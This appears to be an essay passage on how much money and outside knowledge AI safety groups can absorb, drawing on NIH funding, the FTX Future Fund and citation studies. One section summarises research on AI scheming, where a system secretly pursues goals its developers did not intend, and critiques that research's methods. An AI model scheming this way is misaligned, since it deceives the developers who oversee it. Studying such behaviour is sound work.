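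In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each. Donors double the funding from $100 million to $200 million, but employers can find only 250 more suitable researchers this year. If employers spend all the money on salaries, average pay rises to $160,000. Spending has doubled, but the number of researchers has grown by only 25%. Because no money is left over, the field seems to have absorbed it all.

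Goolsbee used data on scientists' wages from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, and found that government research spending raised wages significantly, particularly in defense-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50% too high.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the study covered 1968 to 1994, and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, didn't get the same raises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result. But the government may have bought more weapons in the same years that it paid for more defense research, and weapons manufacturers hire engineers too. The magazine also reported that most of the research money went into higher salaries,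 but in his own summary Goolsbee claimed only that a significant fraction did.

Higher pay also affects employers who get none of the money. If the government bids up the wages of electrical engineers, a computer company has to pay its own engineers more and may do less research. In AI safety, a well-funded nonprofit could do the same to a smaller one by hiring away its staff.

The finding may apply less strongly to AI safety than to national defense. The field is small and can recruit from the much larger number of people who work on AI, so its supply of researchers might grow faster than a country's supply of physicists. According to Forbes ASAP, Goolsbee accepted that research subsidies can draw more people into science over time. A raise may also be worth the money if it keeps a good safety researcher from leaving for an unrelated job at an AI company. But if pay rises quickly while the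 number and quality of researchers stay the same, donors get little for their extra money.

### Doubling a research budget in five years

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, went through a much larger surge. Supporters in Congress had wanted to double its budget over ten years, but the government did it in five, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied this surge as a warning for other sciences. The increase was 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but only 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster.

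The NIH had no trouble finding applicants. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The number of grants had risen by 47% and the number of applications by 43%, so the share of applications that succeeded stayed at around 30%.

Problems began when the growth stopped. The budget rose by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, which meant a cut after inflation. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 24.2% to 16.3% for new proposals and from 49.4% to 35.0% for proposals to continue existing projects. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals, which left them less time for research.

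Competition for grants also increased over the longer run. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that about 60,000 people applied for research grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while the number who got one stayed at about 27,500. By then, the field could have used far more money than it was getting.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money had raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate, and biology and medicine didn't produce a larger share of the country's scientific papers, even though they received a larger share of its research budget. But Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and that counting papers ignores their quality.

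Hur and colleagues used national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to study 3,669 postdocs, who are researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs. After the doubling, postdocs spent longer in these jobs but published no more on average, although immigrants with permanent residency did publish more. The study has no comparison group that went without the extra money. It also measures papers per postdoc, so total output could still have grown because there were more postdocs. Each survey asked about papers from the previous five years, so the 2001 answers include some work from before the doubling.

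Freeman and Van Reenen argued that the speed of the increase was itself wasteful. A new laboratory disrupts existing work while people hire staff and install equipment, and building five at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. Suppose the disruption equals the square of the number of laboratories built in a year. Building one a year for five years causes 1 unit of disruption each year, or 5 in total, while building all five in the first year causes 25 units for the same five laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended choosing a level of research that the government could sustain and moving towards it smoothly.

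Young scientists suffered much of the harm. Laboratories hired many postdocs during the surge, but the number of senior scientists running them barely changed. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* notes that many of the new postdocs came from abroad, since American universities couldn't train people quickly enough. The postdocs then had to compete for permanent jobs just as the growth ended. The economist Adam Jaffe, who favors more money for science, concludes in *Double research funding?* that the surge hurt American life scientists.

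Jaffe's conclusion may be too gloomy. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of medical school faculty with PhDs grew by 48% between 1993 and its peak in 2004. It also reports that, in a group of postdocs who started between 1992 and 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenured research posts at universities. But these postdocs were unusually strong candidates and had started before the surge, so they benefited from a hiring boom at both universities and biotechnology companies. People who trained during the surge may have done worse.

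The main lesson for AI safety donors is that they can prepare for the slowdown after a surge. Unlike Congress, which sets its budget every year, a philanthropist can put money aside and release it gradually. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a little to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when growth slowed. Donors could copy this, especially if their wealth depends on the share price of one AI company.

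But their case for gradual growth assumes no deadline. If safety research is much more useful before the next big advances in AI, it may be worth paying 25 units for five laboratories now instead of 5 units to build them over five years. A donor who chooses speed should still plan for what happens to the new staff when funding slows.

### The Future Fund's fast grants

The closest precedent for a surge of money into AI safety is the FTX Future Fund, which also paid for work on pandemics and other long-term risks. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). After four months, its staff reported about $132 million in 262 grants and investments (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). About $20 million of this was for AI.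 The staff were testing different ways to give money away quickly.

| Method | Who chose the projects | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff-led grants | The fund's own staff, who also found them | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Open call | The fund's staff, from more than 1,700 applications | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 |
| Regranting | More than 100 outsiders with budgets of their own | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |

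The Future Fund's staff gave out more than half the money in a tenth of the grants, often to organizations they already knew. The largest grant was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants itself, so someone still had to find a use for the money after it left the Future Fund.

Regranting relied on outsiders' knowledge of their own fields. Each regrantor could recommend grants from a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund usually approved them within 72 hours after checking for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. By mid-June, less than halfway through, the regrantors had used about $31 million. More than half of them had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

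The unused $70 million didn't necessarily mean that there were too few people to fund. The trial had more than three months left, and the difference between active and inactive regrantors suggests that the amount spent depended partly on who was giving. Beckstead and colleagues also thought that most of the regrants went to opportunities they would otherwise have missed. Regranting took less than half as much of their own staff's time per dollar as the open call did, so for that part of the work, they had relaxed a limit on the donor's side within a few months by changing how they gave.

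The open call went less well. It took about twice as long as the staff had hoped and attracted few founders from outside effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the staff wanted projects that could start small and grow once they had shown promise. This could mean that suitable founders are scarce. A commenter suggested instead that the three-week deadline gave people with full-time jobs too little time to work out a new project. A funder would have to recruit scarce founders, but could fix a short deadline by allowing more time.

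The update is good evidence that a small team can give money away fast, but weak evidence that the recipients used it well, because the staff were judging their own grants within months of making them. They had planned a fuller review for the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November, so they never got to carry it out under normal conditions. Fortune (2022) reported that the team resigned and said it would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

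A donor's reliability also affects how much a charity can safely spend. The news organization ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations, with further payments due in 2023 and 2024. After the collapse, the foundation put those payments on hold, and ProPublica said it would continue the work with other funding. A charity without other funding might sensibly hire fewer people than it could manage, in case a later payment never comes.

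Charities also turn money down for reasons that have nothing to do with their capacity. Kahn reports that the Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but that the charity's trustees rejected the money after looking into the offer. In a simple count of money offered and money spent, that $7.5 million would look like money the organization couldn't absorb.

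## How well do AI safety groups absorb outside knowledge?

Cohen and Levinthal asked whether firms can recognize, assimilate and use outside knowledge. Discussions of how much money and how many people AI safety groups can absorb leave out that question. A group can have all the money and staff it can manage and still spend a year reinventing something that another field published long ago.

Nobody has measured this directly. The table lists four signs of low absorptive capacity for knowledge, each of which could also have an innocent explanation.

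| Sign | Why it might mean low capacity | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers rarely cite neighboring fields | They don't know the work exists | The work isn't relevant to theirs |
| They rediscover known results | They didn't look, or didn't recognize the results when they saw them | The other field uses different words, which makes its results hard to find |
| They choose recruits for a shared background | They can't judge other kinds of experience | The job really needs that background |
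| They dismiss outside methods | They know too little to see the value | They tried the methods and got poor results |

### Who cites and works with whom

The clearest evidence on citations concerns a single technique, the reward model, which scores an AI system's answers during training so that the system learns to give answers that score well. An evaluation metric also scores answers, but to judge how good a system is. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) sampled up to 300 papers a year on each topic from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations were between the two fields. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models.

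This separation led researchers to overlook a useful tool. One team that built a test for reward models concluded that judging difficult translations would take more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tried any of the metrics that translation researchers use. Gehrmann tried a small one that was three years old. It scored 86 on translations from English into Chinese, where the best large model scored 80, and it nearly matched the best large model on English into German. It did much worse on translations into English.

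Gehrmann sorted papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, which makes the percentages rough. Developers throughout the AI industry also use reward models, so the result isn't specific to safety groups.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, a neighboring field that deals with harms such as biased or unaccountable decisions. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1% of the ties between co-authors joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. But just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had worked on topics from both fields. The published percentages suggest that the 83.1% figure either leaves these people out or assigns each of them to one field, so it probably overstates how separate the fields are.

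Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. These people look like Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most research networks have a few very well-connected people, whether or not the network is divided. The separation between the fields does seem real but moderate, since 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

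Other AI researchers also favor their own communities when they cite papers. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) traced 573,126 citation links among papers on language, machine learning and computer vision. Each community cited itself more than chance would predict, and the others less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular. AI safety may be no more insular than these fields, but none of the studies compares them.

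The divide may also be narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, and found that the safety papers became more like the ethics papers over time. This could mean that safety researchers are learning from ethics researchers, but people can use similar words without reading each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making papers sound more alike.

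### Rediscovering how to look inside a model

The best-documented case of rediscovery is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does by studying its internal workings. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount how the term began with researchers who studied image models. Around 2021, these researchers turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP because they worried about AI risk, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums and chat servers that few NLP researchers read.

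The newcomers therefore missed some lessons from earlier work. NLP researchers had long used probes, which are simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity, and had learned that a badly designed probe can appear to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods have many of the same weaknesses, and that the newcomers are repeating old debates about them.

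Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and part of their evidence is irritated posts on social media. But they credit the newcomers with real advances, such as working out how pairs of components inside a model work together to continue a repeated pattern. They also saw signs in 2024 that the two groups were coming together.

Since then, the newcomers seem to have taken in much of what they had missed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers have adopted probing so thoroughly that people now often classify it as a mechanistic method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats probes and other NLP methods as useful complements to mechanistic analysis, and sometimes substitutes for it. The main difficulty was probably finding the older work. Once the groups were in contact, it helped that they were already doing similar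 things, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict.

### Learning from more distant fields

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that most measure neither properly. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

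Suppose a model refuses 95% of each of two kinds of harmful request. If one kind makes up 1 in 1,000 real queries and the other 1 in 20, the model will give harmful answers to the second kind 50 times as often, even though it scores the same on tests of both.

This looks like low absorptive capacity, because the engineers' methods are decades old and public. But the test designers may know these methods and still prefer pass rates because they are easier to calculate. In Zahra and George's terms, the designers would then lack realized rather than potential capacity. Yu and colleagues also define AI safety broadly, as any effort to prevent harm from AI, so some of the designers may have little to do with the groups AI safety funders support.

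A more encouraging case comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. The paper warns that scheming research risks the same mistakes.

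A researcher who helped write one of the criticized papers agreed online that it should have been clearer about what counted as the behavior it described, but objected to how Summerfield and colleagues had portrayed another study. A better test of whether researchers have *used* the lesson would be whether they now specify in advance what would count as scheming.

### The charge of insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the fullest case that the field is closed off. It describes researchers who share funders, training programs, forums and often homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how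 to write such papers, and they are too busy. The first reason would worry Cohen and Levinthal most, because researchers who talk only to their colleagues can't know what outsiders could teach them.

Academic critics describe something similar. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions sustain a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls this community insular, with its own terms and sources. Both explain how a group could overlook outside work, but neither measures how much it overlooks.

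One reply to the charge of insularity is that AI safety has always been part of a wider tradition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that they continue engineers' long-standing work on reliability, control and security. This is good evidence against the view that the whole field is about human extinction, but weaker evidence against insularity. The search ended in November 2023 and left out the forums where many of the researchers accused of insularity publish. Researchers can also work on reliability without having read any reliability engineering.

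Universities share some of the blame. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the study of existential risks from AI as "very fringe." Lane and Lubatkin argued that absorptive capacity is a property of a pair of organizations, and here neither side seems to have learned very well from the other.

### Experienced outsiders

Hiring can bring in outside knowledge, but only if the employer can tell what a candidate knows and find a use for it. In interviews in 2026, 18 experienced professionals described their attempts to enter AI safety, and 7 leaders and recruiters gave the organizations' view. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, health care and technology. Thirteen called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

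Some of their accounts closely match low capacity in the theory's sense. Three organizations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. A candidate with about 15 years' experience in digital products found that organizations couldn't think of a way to use those skills. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test candidates' values instead tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and which terms they knew. This finding is the most persuasive because these people were describing their own side's practices, but there were only five of them.

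The 18 professionals may not be typical. Most came forward after an earlier article about the same problem, and people who had changed careers easily had less reason to come forward. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking. Organizations also have some reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

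A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that organizations say they badly need senior managers but consider only those already versed in effective altruism. The writer argues that good managers rarely have time for the movement's long reading lists and are used to employers who recruit them for general skills and let them learn the subject on the job. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion, and the post gives no figures.

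In another discussion, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group gave a partial answer. The manager doesn't mind whether candidates know the community's vocabulary, but wants them to take the risks seriously and to think that advanced AI may come fairly soon. The manager had made an effort to hire outsiders, and admitted that this might be unusual. Another participant guessed that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement. If that is roughly right, many outsiders never get a chance to apply.

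Organizations can also use outsiders' knowledge without hiring them permanently. One participant introduces lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to groups that work on AI policy and other causes. The lobbyists don't have to join the community, and the groups get help from people who know how legislatures work. But much of the expertise may leave with the expert, a drawback Singh and Agrawal also found with inventors.

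### When a shared background helps

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger. A shared background also saves time afterwards, because people who already agree on what they are worried about can start work without the month that strangers from different professions may need to understand each other.

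A small team with an urgent and well-defined task may be right to choose people who think alike. Cohen and Levinthal's theory allows for this, since they recommended partial overlap in what people know, not as much diversity as possible.

But they also thought diversity mattered more when nobody could tell where the next useful idea would come from, and AI safety seems to be in that position. Its researchers disagree about which methods are promising. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and the publication Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in that area.

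A field can get by with teams whose members are alike as long as the teams differ from each other, because one team may understand what the others have missed. But if all the teams recruit from the same fellowships and forums, they are likely to miss the same things.

How much shared background a recruit needs also depends on the job. One adviser to job-seekers thinks familiarity with the community matters less for operations, communications, information security and hands-on research than for strategy, fundraising and leadership. This seems sensible. A new finance director can learn what the organization does in a few weeks, but a head of strategy who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous may keep reopening questions the rest of the staff consider settled. Organizations that require the same background for both jobs will needlessly turn away good finance directors.

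### Judging an unfamiliar proposal

Grantmakers have to recognize the value of other people's knowledge, which is the first part of Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity. Imagine a grantmaker with a background in machine learning who receives two proposals. The first is from a recent MATS fellow who wants to improve a probing method. The grantmaker knows the research, calls two people who have supervised the applicant, and decides within a day.

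The second is from an aviation accident investigator who wants to set up a confidential system for AI companies to report near misses. To judge it, the grantmaker would need to know why such systems work in aviation, how much they depend on regulators, and whether other investigators respect the applicant. Without this knowledge, the grantmaker may reject a good plan because it lacks the usual vocabulary, or fund a bad one because it sounds fresh.

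The knowledge and funding senses of absorptive capacity are connected, because what a funder knows can limit how much money it can spend well. Suppose a funder has $60 million and receives 60 good proposals for $1 million each, but its grantmakers know enough to recognize only 40 of them as good. The funder spends $40 million and concludes that the field can't absorb more. Hiring more grantmakers with the same training would only get the same 40 proposals approved sooner, but hiring someone who understands the other 20 would let the funder spend the remaining $20 million well. The shortage of grantmakers that Muehlhauser described could therefore be partly a shortage of particular kinds of knowledge.

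Nobody has shown how often this happens. A funder could find out by asking outside specialists to reassess a sample of the proposals it rejected. The closest evidence comes from the FTX Future Fund, whose regrantors found opportunities that its staff thought they would have missed. But the staff may have lacked the time or contacts to find those opportunities, rather than the knowledge to judge them.

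Funders can ask specialists to review unfamiliar proposals, though they need some knowledge of a field to choose good reviewers. They could also learn by making grants, as firms in Cohen and Levinthal's model learn by doing research. A funder that makes a few small grants in accident investigation will find out who does good work and how projects tend to fail, if its grantmakers have time to follow the projects. Some of those grants will be mistakes, but a funder that waits until it can judge such work confidently may never start, like a firm locked out of a field because it didn't invest early.
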